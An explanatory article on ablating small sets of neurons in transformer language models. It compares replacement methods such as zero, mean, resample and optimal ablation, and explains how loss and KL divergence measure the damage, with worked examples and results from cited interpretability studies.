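# Ablating small sets of neurons in transformer language models: what loss and KL divergence measure and what they show

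## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what does it mean to remove one?

Neuron ablation tests how much a small part of a neural network matters. A researcher switches off one or more of the network's internal units, runs the network on the same input as before, and compares the two outputs. A language model's outputs are predictions of text, so the comparison shows how much worse, or how different, the predictions become without those units.

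Nearly all current language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. Most of the units that researchers ablate, or switch off, are in the transformer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. The easiest way to see what switching off a unit does is to follow a piece of text through the whole model.

### From a token to a prediction

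A transformer first splits its input, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, each embedding has 768 numbers.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it as a plain sum:

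stream after layer L = embedding + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer L

In this formula, a layer can only add to the stream, so it erases what an earlier layer wrote by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) saw hints in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that some MLP neurons do this, because their output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights. Removing such a neuron would leave something in the stream that the intact model erases.

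The attention part of a layer moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted blend of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The vector at "is" gets its information about France this way. The MLP block then works on each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings information about "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one position's stream, where an MLP block combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

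After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position to a standard size. This step, called normalisation, also comes before every attention and MLP block. The model then multiplies the result by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

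Two scores measure how well the model's probabilities predict a text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens of the text. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is 4 here, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens every time. An ablation that halved all those probabilities would raise the loss by 0.69 nats and double the perplexity to 8. Many studies also report the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the ablation.

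### The MLP block as a sum over neurons

An MLP block takes the normalised stream vector x, expands it into a longer list of numbers, applying a nonlinear function in the process, and projects the result back to the width of the stream. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines a neuron as one entry of that longer list. This is the usual meaning, though a study may count something else.

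The projection back is a matrix multiplication, which is just a sum with one term per neuron. Leaving out constant offsets, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) breaks the block up like this:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, a single number, and wᵢ is its output vector, which has the same dimension as the residual stream. The activation changes with the text, but the output vector is fixed after training, so the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream.

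Models differ in how they compute the activation. In GPT-2 it is

aᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where kᵢ is the neuron's input vector, bᵢ is a constant, and the dot product measures how well the stream matches the input vector. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly as they are and squashes negative ones to almost nothing (it never goes below about −0.17). Llama, Meta's family of open models, has a gated form with two input vectors per neuron:

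aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

SiLU has much the same shape as GELU, but the second factor in a Llama neuron's activation can be positive or negative. The neuron can therefore add a large multiple of its output vector at one token and subtract a large multiple at the next, whereas a GPT-2 neuron can add a large multiple but subtract only a small one. Both models sum their neurons' contributions in the same way. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes a gated neuron's contribution as its activation times its row of the down-projection matrix, which maps the list of activations back to the residual stream.

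Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation aᵢ with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. The simplest choice, though not always the best, is zero, which removes the term aᵢwᵢ from the sum. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, do this by multiplying the activations by a mask that is 0 for each neuron under test and 1 for every other neuron. They apply the mask at every token position except the first, the "attention sink", where attention heads tend to put much of their weight regardless of the text. The removal is therefore incomplete, because the neuron still writes at the first position and later positions can use that output through attention.

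Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the block has three neurons, with activations 2, 0 and 0.5 at some token and output vectors (1, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4). The block adds (2, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2) to the stream. If the first neuron is zeroed, the block adds (0, 2) instead. Zeroing the second neuron changes nothing at this token because its activation is already 0, even though its output vector is the largest of the three. It may still have a large effect at other tokens where it is active, so the measured effect of an ablation always depends on the text used to measure it.

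Ablating a neuron does not change the activations of the other neurons in its layer, because they read the residual stream before the ablated neuron writes to it. But every later layer reads a slightly different vector. Later attention heads carry the difference to later positions, and normalisation rescales the rest of the stream as a result.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 each, or 458,752. Each GPT-2 neuron has 1,537 parameters (768 input weights, 768 output weights and the constant), and each Llama neuron has 12,288. Llama's MLP neurons hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. The size of a "small set" varies a lot between studies. Some remove a single neuron, while Liu and colleagues removed 2,534 from GPT-2 Small (6.9% of the total) and 4,157 from Llama-3.1-8B (0.9%).

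These neurons also all add their outputs to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. GPT-2 Small has 48 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and Llama-3.1-8B has 112. Their output vectors therefore can't all be orthogonal, and one neuron's output will usually overlap with those of many others.

### Four things that papers call a neuron

Besides the MLP hidden unit described so far, papers use "neuron" for one coordinate of an MLP block's output, one coordinate of the residual stream, or a unit inside attention. Removing each of these is a different intervention, so results about one can't be assumed to hold for another.

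Even the usual meaning of "neuron" is somewhat ambiguous. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) point out that in a gated block "the neuron" can be either the gate's output or the up-projection's output (uᵢ · x), and they choose the up-projection. The choice makes no difference for zero ablation, because the two outputs are multiplied together and setting either to zero removes the same term. It matters when a researcher ranks neurons by their activations or replaces an activation with a nonzero value.

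Unlike a neuron, a coordinate of the block's output sums one number from the output vector of every neuron in the layer. Zeroing one coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B removes one entry from each of 14,336 output vectors but removes no neuron entirely. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) wrecked a 72-billion-parameter model by zeroing three units, but the units they studied in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* were mostly output coordinates. They also count over 1.1 billion neurons in that model, Qwen2.5-72B, but it has 80 layers of 29,568 MLP hidden units, or about 2.4 million in total. A figure of "three in a billion" therefore can't be compared with percentages from a study that counts hidden units.

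Zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream itself has a broader effect, because it erases what the embedding and all earlier layers, including attention, have written to that coordinate. Later layers can write to it again unless the researcher zeroes it at every layer, in which case the model can no longer use that coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues doubt that such a coordinate is a meaningful unit. If one rotated the residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, all the coordinates would change but the model would behave exactly as before. They therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes any particular coordinate special, and that the same is true of an MLP block's output. MLP activations do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and a similar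 rotation would generally change the model's behavior.

This argument covers only what the architecture requires, and training may still make some coordinates different from others. If coordinates were interchangeable in practice, it would be very odd for three of them to matter as much as they do in Qin and colleagues' experiments. The argument is a good reason not to assume that a coordinate has a meaning of its own, but it is only weak evidence that no coordinate can be critical.

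Inside attention, *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) treats each row or column of the query, key and value matrices as a neuron. An attention head computes its weights from the dot products of the query vector at the current position with the key vectors at earlier positions. Zeroing one entry of the query vector removes one term from each dot product, which changes how much the head draws on each position. Zeroing one entry of the value vectors leaves that head's weights unchanged but removes part of the information it passes on. A query neuron writes nothing to the residual stream, so removing it is not equivalent to dropping a neuron's term from the MLP sum.

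### Lesions, pruning and the case for a causal test

Neuron ablation descends from brain lesion studies and network pruning. In lesion studies, neurologists infer what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after it is damaged. Saki Norouzi and colleagues model their work on this tradition, which has used lesions and brain imaging to study questions such as whether nouns and verbs depend on the same tissue. In pruning, engineers delete units that a network can do without, to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Ablation researchers also delete units, but they are more often looking for those whose removal harms the network's performance.

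An artificial network is a much better subject than a brain for studying the effects of removing neurons, because researchers can remove exactly the neurons they choose, restore them afterward, and run the intact and damaged models on the same sentence.

Researchers can also study a neuron without removing it, by collecting the texts on which its activation is highest. If those texts are all in French, they might label it a French neuron. This shows a correlation but doesn't show whether anything later in the network uses the signal. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, so a label that fits the top examples may miss much of what the neuron does.

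Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested how well a unit's activity predicts its importance in networks that classify images. For each unit they computed a selectivity index, (m − r)/(m + r), where m is the unit's average activity on the class of image that activates it most and r is its average activity on all the others. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. Then they ablated units and recorded the damage to the network's performance. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, which is close to zero, and many highly selective units could be removed with little damage. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective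 units tended to matter less, an effect that came mostly from the early layers.

Morcos and colleagues studied image networks, and they acknowledge that selectivity for a class is a crude measure. Still, their result casts doubt on judging a unit's importance by what it responds to. Barez and colleagues now say a neuron stands for "blue" only if it is active on that word and close to zero elsewhere, and if manipulating it also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things.

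Liu and colleagues followed the same order in a language model. They first looked for neurons whose average activation was higher on more story-like texts, then zeroed them to see whether predictions worsened more on those texts. They removed the neurons as a set because testing thousands of them one at a time would have taken too much computation, so they claim a causal role only for the set as a whole, not for any individual neuron.

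## What value should take the place of the neuron's activation?

Liu and colleagues switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero. Other researchers use the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a different text, and the choice can matter a lot. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) overwrote the same groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in three ways. Accuracy on arithmetic, logic and code tasks fell by 6.2 percentage points with zeros and by 32.9 with activations from a slightly altered version of each problem.

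### How the overwriting works

The experiment needs two runs of the model on the same text.

1. Run the intact model and store its next-token probabilities.
2. Start a second run and pause at the layer that contains the neuron. The neuron now has an activation a(x), where x is the text.
3. Overwrite a(x) with a replacement value r, at every token position or only at some.
4. Let the run finish. The later layers compute their outputs as usual, but from a residual stream that has moved by (r − a(x)) times the neuron's output vector.
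5. Compare the new probabilities with the stored ones, or with the tokens that actually came next.

If the set spans several layers, the researcher pauses the forward pass at each of those layers to replace the activations. A neuron in a later layer then gets its replacement value no matter how the earlier ablations changed its input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, leave the first position unchanged when they set activations to zero, as Liu and colleagues do. Li and Janson's first token is always the same padding token, so its activations are the same for every text and carry no information about the input. But the first position is also an attention sink, and overwriting it could cause damage that has little to do with what the neuron computes.

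Token positions and replacement values are two of the six choices in ablation that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Others include the size of the unit and whether the researcher ablates the chosen set or everything outside it. The paper compares seven well-known studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

### Six replacement values

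Zero ablation sets r = 0, which drops the neuron's term from the MLP sum.

Mean ablation sets r to the neuron's average activation over a reference set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, has a useful way to compare the two. It splits an activation into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A neuron's activation on a text x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over the reference set and δ(x) is its deviation from that average on x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Mean ablation therefore preserves anything the neuron does in the same way on every reference text.

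The reference set is therefore part of the method. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses zeros for one group of neurons and means from texts in a different language for another. Those means fit the tested sentence much less well than means from its own language would. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 prompts. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean is just that prompt's own activation, so nothing is removed. They fixed this by pooling the later positions.

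Peak ablation sets r to the neuron's most common activation. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed it in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin.

Resample ablation sets r = a(x′), where x′ is another text drawn at random from the same source. The neuron produces this value on x′, but the value is unrelated to the original text.

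Counterfactual ablation also uses a(x′), but x′ is a matched variant of x. In Li and Janson's example, x is a sentence about Mary and John at the store that stops at "Mary gave the apple to", and GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "John". x′ has the same wording but random, distinct names. Han and colleagues pair "The keys on the table" with "The key on the table", which changes the correct verb from plural to singular. The two versions need to line up token by token, so Han and colleagues discarded pairs of unequal length. For many behaviours, nobody knows how to write such pairs.

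Optimal ablation sets r to whichever constant does the least damage. Li and Janson introduced it, and it needs more explanation than the others.

In five of these methods, r is statistically independent of the input, which Li and Janson call total ablation. Counterfactual ablation is partial in their terms, because x′ shares most of its words with x, so the neuron's activation on x′ can still carry useful information about x.

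### One neuron, worked through

If a neuron's activation is −0.1 on 95% of tokens and 3.0 on the other 5%, its mean is 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.055, a value it never takes. The table gives this neuron's shift r − a(x) for each method. If the neuron's output vector has length 1, the residual stream moves by a distance of |r − a(x)|.

| Method | Replacement r | Shift on a common token | Shift on a rare token | Average squared shift |
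|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +0.1 | −3.0 | 0.460 |
| Mean | 0.055 | +0.155 | −2.945 | 0.456 |
| Peak | −0.1 | 0 | −3.1 | 0.481 |
| Resample | −0.1 or 3.0 | 0, but +3.1 one time in 20 | −3.1, but 0 one time in 20 | 0.913 |
| Counterfactual | activation on the variant | 0 or +3.1 | 0 or −3.1 | depends on the pairs |

On rare tokens, zero, mean and peak ablation have nearly the same effect. They differ on common tokens, where peak ablation changes nothing and mean ablation shifts the residual stream a little every time. Unlike the other three, resampling sometimes makes the neuron fire where it would otherwise be quiet. For any neuron, the average squared shift from resampling is exactly twice that from mean ablation, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw.

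The small shifts can add up over a set. Suppose 1,000 such neurons all fire on French and on nothing else, with output vectors that point in random directions. On English text, mean ablation would move the stream by about 0.155 × √1000 ≈ 4.9, which is more than one of these neurons adds when it fires. Zero ablation would move it by about 3.2 and peak ablation not at all. A researcher testing whether the neurons matter only for French could therefore see some harm on English text that comes only from the replacement value.

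The table has no row for optimal ablation because the best constant depends on how the later layers respond to the shift. If damage grew with the square of the shift, equally at all tokens, the best constant would be the mean, 0.055. If damage grew in proportion to the size of the shift, the best constant would be the peak of the distribution, −0.1. If false alarms had no effect on the later layers, the best constant would be 3.0, and ablation would do no damage.

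### Lost information and misleading values

Ablating a neuron can worsen a model's predictions in two ways. The later layers lose the information about the text that the neuron's activation carried, and they also receive a replacement value that may carry false information. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing, and they want to measure only deletion.

Suppose a classifier sees two equally likely inputs with different labels and depends on a single component to tell them apart. If that component's information is removed and the model's output reflects the resulting uncertainty, it gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the component's information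 about the actual input, so the difference in loss comes entirely from spoofing, which is the false information carried by the inserted value.

Spoofing can also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. If two neurons always fire together and a researcher zeroes one of them, the next layer receives only half of the usual pattern and may respond badly. Pochinkov and colleagues similarly suppose that each neuron has a default activation, usually near zero, and that a replacement adds more "noise" the further it is from that default. On this view, the information lost is the same for any constant, but the noise depends on which constant is used.

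Many researchers prefer counterfactual or resample ablation because it avoids unnatural values, which is the reason Han and colleagues give for not using zeros. Each neuron's new value is natural on its own, but its combination with the other neurons' values may not be. Li and Janson point out that one can usually calculate a neuron's activation almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. If so, changing one neuron and leaving the others alone nearly always creates a combination that no real text would produce. Being off-distribution in this sense is almost unavoidable, and it is harmless when the later layers treat the new combination like the old one.

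### What optimal ablation removes, and what it leaves in

For a single neuron, Li and Janson's optimal constant is

r\* = the r that minimises the average of L(M(x, r), M(x)) over texts x

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, r) is the prediction with the neuron held at r, and L measures how far apart the two are. The target is therefore the original model's own output, and the true next token doesn't enter into it.

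No other total ablation can do less damage by this measure. Let g(r) be the average damage when the neuron is held at r. If a method draws r at random, independently of the text, its average damage is the average of g(r) over its draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(r\*). Zero, mean and peak ablation each hold the neuron at a single fixed r, so they can't do less damage than g(r\*) either.

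Zero ablation and optimal ablation both remove all of the neuron's information about the text, so any extra harm from zero ablation must come from using zero as the replacement value. Li and Janson find the constant for optimal ablation by gradient descent, starting from the mean activation. The search may miss the true minimum, in which case the measured damage from optimal ablation is somewhat too high.

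The mean would be the best constant if the later layers were linear and L were squared distance. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean is only a reasonable starting point.

Some spoofing remains even at r\*. If a component always carries strong and exact information, every value it could take will suggest a particular input, so no constant is neutral. The fitted constant may also err in the other direction by activating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson accept this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms. However, work on self-repair suggests that later layers often have spare mechanisms.

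The practical drawback is that a researcher has to refit the constants for every candidate set, because the best values depend on which other units are ablated at the same time.

Training the model with dropout can also reduce spoofing. Dropout zeroes random units during training, so the later layers learn to treat a zero as "no information". But Li and Janson note that it also pushes the model to keep copies of the same computation in many places. These copies make it harder to work out what each part of the model does.

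### Early comparisons of the methods

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues compared replacing activations with zero and replacing them with their mean in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, tracking accuracy as they ablated more and more units. Zeros reduced accuracy significantly less, so they used zeros in all their other experiments. This result makes sense because the networks used ReLU, which turns every negative input into 0. Zero is therefore an ordinary "off" state for a unit, while its mean may be a value it rarely takes. GPT-2's GELU neurons are similar, though their resting value is often slightly negative. This reason for treating zero as "off" doesn't apply to a coordinate of the residual stream or the output of an attention head.

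Pochinkov and colleagues made the comparison in language models, including OPT-1.3B and Mistral 7B, on 100,000 tokens of text. They ablated random units inside attention in steps of 10% until all were ablated, and repeated this with three random seeds. With half the units ablated, the loss in OPT rose from 2.24 to 2.93 under peak ablation, 3.09 under mean ablation and 3.19 under zero ablation. In Mistral it rose from 1.89 to 2.35, 2.43 and 2.49, respectively. The methods rank the same in both models, but the gaps between them are about as large as the variation between seeds, so this is weak evidence that peak ablation is better.

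Resampling was much worse, with losses between 4.26 and 5.88, but Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement activations from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text. Activations from real documents would probably have done less harm. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, activations from random tokens even did the least damage of all at 90% removal.

These results are also hard to apply to small sets of MLP neurons. They come from ablating half of all attention units, which is a far larger ablation. Most of those units also have activations spread symmetrically around zero, so the peak and mean of their activations are both close to zero. Pochinkov and colleagues chose attention units partly to avoid the lopsided activations of MLP neurons, but the three methods would probably differ most on those neurons.

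Li and Janson found much larger differences when they ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, one at a time, on prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing.

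The methods also ranked the components' importance differently. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the older measures when good input pairs exist. Its ranking of the 156 components correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with the rankings from mean ablation and resampling, and only 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

The ratios would probably be less extreme for a single neuron, because the fit would have only one constant to adjust. An MLP block in GPT-2 Small writes 768 numbers at each position, so its fit has 768 constants. For a set of 2,000 neurons, the fit would have 2,000 constants, and the ratios could be just as extreme as for the block.

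### Do the conclusions survive a change of method?

Since these comparisons, which date from 2024 or earlier, several researchers have repeated their main experiment with a second replacement value, which tests more directly whether the choice affects their conclusions. Often it makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on grade-school maths problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference well within the variation between samples. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) also found hardly any difference when it replaced weights with the overall mean weight instead of zero, but this is a weak test because the mean weight is so close to zero.

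In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied residual-stream coordinates in seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they zeroed the 1% of coordinates that responded most strongly to it. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed a random 1%. When they used means instead of zeros, ablating the selected coordinates again did more harm than ablating random ones. The two methods should agree most closely where average activations are near zero, because they then insert nearly the same value.

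The choice of replacement value can change a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied connections between components and found a small advantage for circuits tested on the same kind of input they came from. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation. Zero ablation couldn't resolve this disagreement, because it removed 71–95% of the connections and left the larger models with an accuracy below 0.4%.

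Which method disrupts the model less also varies from case to case. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) ablated neurons in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and used zeros because means gave more variable results.

Two studies from 2026 provide the best evidence on sets of MLP neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. For each task, they picked a set of neurons by a gradient-based score, ablated it, and measured the drop in accuracy on all six tasks. They measured each of the 180 drops twice, once setting the neurons' activations to zero and once setting them to their means over altered versions of the test task's prompts. The drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 for one scoring method and 0.80 for the other. For smaller sets of neurons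 that scored highly on at least 75% or 85% of a task's examples, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98.

A correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, so an individual result can change quite a bit. For one scoring method, using means instead of zeros reduced the damage beyond that of a random control set from 0.48 and 0.49 of original accuracy to 0.39 and 0.36 in the two Llama models. But the evidence for the main conclusion, that removing a task's own neurons harms performance on it most, was slightly stronger with means. The gap in damage between removing a task's own neurons and removing another task's grew from 29.4 to 36.1 points for one scoring method and from 26.8 to 30.7 for the other.

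Han and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5-32B. They ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on other tasks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks from the same domain.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
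| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

On tasks from other domains, ablating the same neurons lowers scores by at most 3.6 points with counterfactual values and at most 0.7 with means or zeros. The paper's conclusion that different domains rely on largely different neurons therefore holds under all three methods. However, the sizes of the drops depend on the method, and so does their order. Formal reasoning scores fall most with counterfactual values and means, while language scores fall most with zeros.

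Counterfactual ablation is the harshest method here, but in Li and Janson's experiment it came closest to the mildest method, probably because the pairs differ. Replacing Mary and John with random names removes the information about who should get the apple. Replacing "keys" with "key" supplies the opposite information, and Han and colleagues say their values actively mislead the model. Only the first procedure comes close to simple removal, although both have the same name.

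### Compared with what?

Suppose a neuron outputs 2.0 on every addition problem and about 0 on everything else, and later layers need that signal to treat the text as arithmetic. Zeroing the neuron would ruin the model's addition. Mean ablation with addition problems as the reference set would do no harm, because it would leave the neuron at 2.0. Optimal ablation fitted on addition problems would also do no harm. If the reference set were ordinary web text, the mean would be close to 0, and mean ablation would do about as much damage as zeroing.

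These results are all correct, but they rest on different comparisons. The neuron matters a great deal compared with its absence but not at all compared with what it does on other sums, because it doesn't help the model distinguish 47 + 63 from 47 + 64. More data can't show which of these is its "true" importance, so a researcher has to choose which comparison to make. Someone who plans to delete neurons permanently to shrink a model should use zeros, since that is what deletion does. Someone looking for the neurons that distinguish singular from plural subjects should use matched pairs. Optimal ablation suits a researcher who wants to know how well the rest of the model could perform, with its current weights, without the neuron's information. It can't show how well a model trained without the neuron would perform, because training would have shaped the other weights differently.

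## How do loss and KL divergence measure the damage?

At every position in the text, the intact model produces a probability distribution P over the next token, and the ablated model produces another, Q. Loss depends only on the probability each model gives to the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares P and Q across all possible tokens, regardless of which one came next. An ablation can lower a model's loss and still produce a large KL divergence, so the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron.

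### The two formulas

For a text with T positions, where xₜ is the token that comes next at position t,

loss increase = (1/T) Σₜ [ln Pₜ(xₜ) − ln Qₜ(xₜ)]

The change in loss is positive if the ablated model predicts the text worse and negative if it predicts it better. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the ablated model's perplexity to the original model's. Qin and colleagues use base 10, so a change of 1 on their scale is 2.30 nats. They call a set of neurons critical if removing it causes a change of at least 1, which means perplexity rises at least tenfold.

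The KL divergence at a single position is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually average this over positions too. A token whose probability rises after the ablation contributes a negative term, but the positive terms always outweigh the negative ones unless P and Q are identical, in which case the sum is zero.

### When the two agree

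Let D be the true distribution of the next token, meaning how often each token would follow if the same context came up many times. The intact model's expected loss in that context is the entropy of D, which is the loss of a perfect model, plus KL(D‖P). The ablated model's expected loss is the same entropy plus KL(D‖Q). Subtracting one from the other gives

expected loss increase = KL(D‖Q) − KL(D‖P) = Σᵥ D(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

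The last expression is the formula for KL(P‖Q) with the weights P(v) replaced by D(v). The loss increase therefore equals KL(P‖Q) when D = P, that is, when the intact model's probabilities are exactly right, and otherwise only by coincidence.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the intact model gives them probabilities P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and an ablation changes these to Q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0 = 0.090 nats. The change in loss depends on what the text is really like:

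| True distribution D | KL(P‖Q) | Expected change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as in the intact model | 0.090 | +0.090 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), halfway between | 0.090 | −0.002 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), as in the ablated model | 0.090 | −0.093 |

KL divergence measures any change the neuron makes to the predictions, whether or not it helps, while loss measures only whether the neuron helped. In the last row, removing the neuron improves the predictions. In the middle row, the neuron moves a fifth of the probability from one token to another, but its average effect on the loss is close to zero.

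A good language model's P should be fairly close to D, so one might expect loss and KL divergence to agree in practice. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) has some evidence on this. It builds models of intermediate size by patching layers of a large "teacher" model into a smaller one, and compares several ways of choosing the layers. Choosing by perplexity worked about as well as choosing by KL divergence from the teacher on classification tasks, and similarly or worse on text generation. The paper attributes the similarity to the two measures carrying nearly the same signal when the teacher is strong.

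There is less reason to expect this for single neurons. If an ablation adds an amount δ(v) to the logit of each token, then

expected loss increase = KL(P‖Q) + Σᵥ (P(v) − D(v)) δ(v)

The second term is positive if the ablation raises the probability of tokens to which the model already assigns too much, and negative if it lowers their probability. For small δ, the KL divergence is about half the variance of δ under P. Making the ablation's effect ten times smaller therefore makes the KL divergence about a hundred times smaller, but the second term only ten times smaller. If the effect is small enough, the change in loss mostly reflects the intact model's errors, even if those errors are slight.

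Researchers often estimate the effects of thousands of ablations at once from gradients, which describe how the output would respond to a tiny change. The same formula explains why this fails for KL divergence. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, points out that KL divergence has zero slope at the unablated model, so a gradient estimate of it is zero however large the real effect is. Elimadi therefore ran each ablation separately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead uses a measure based on the small-change form. This measure weighs the change in logits by how sensitive the original output distribution is to it, and can be computed without gradients or correct answers.

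Adding up the KL divergences from ablating neurons one at a time doesn't give the KL divergence from ablating them together. If two neurons shift the logits in the same small way, removing both produces about four times the KL divergence of removing either one.

### One attention head, three scores

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured the same ablations with both KL and loss in *Copy Suppression*. They studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small, not an MLP neuron, but the comparison of metrics applies to any unit. The head mainly suppresses copying. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers the logit for repeating it, which leaves more probability for "war".

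To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues stripped the head's output of nearly everything except copy suppression. They compared the remaining damage with the damage from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, which is the part that reaches the output without passing through later layers. If stripping the head did a quarter as much damage as ablating it, for example, copy suppression would explain 75%. They tried three measures of damage on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data:

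| Measure of damage | Share explained by copy suppression |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the intact model | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |

The two loss figures differ so much because increases and decreases in loss cancel in a net average. Suppose ablating the head raises the loss by 1.0 on one token and lowers it by 0.8 on another, while stripping it raises the loss by 0.42 and lowers it by 0.40. The net changes average 0.1 for ablation and 0.01 for stripping, where the increase and decrease almost cancel, so copy suppression explains 90% of the head's effect. The absolute changes average 0.9 and 0.41, so by that measure it explains only 54%.

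This kind of cancellation is common in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues found that the copy-suppressing head they studied harms the prediction on almost as many tokens as it helps. The 5% of tokens on which it helps most account for half of its benefit. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, and two heads (one in layer 8, one in layer 9) are harmful on most tokens even though their average effect is beneficial. A unit whose ablation leaves the average loss unchanged may therefore still help on some tokens and hurt on others by nearly equal amounts.

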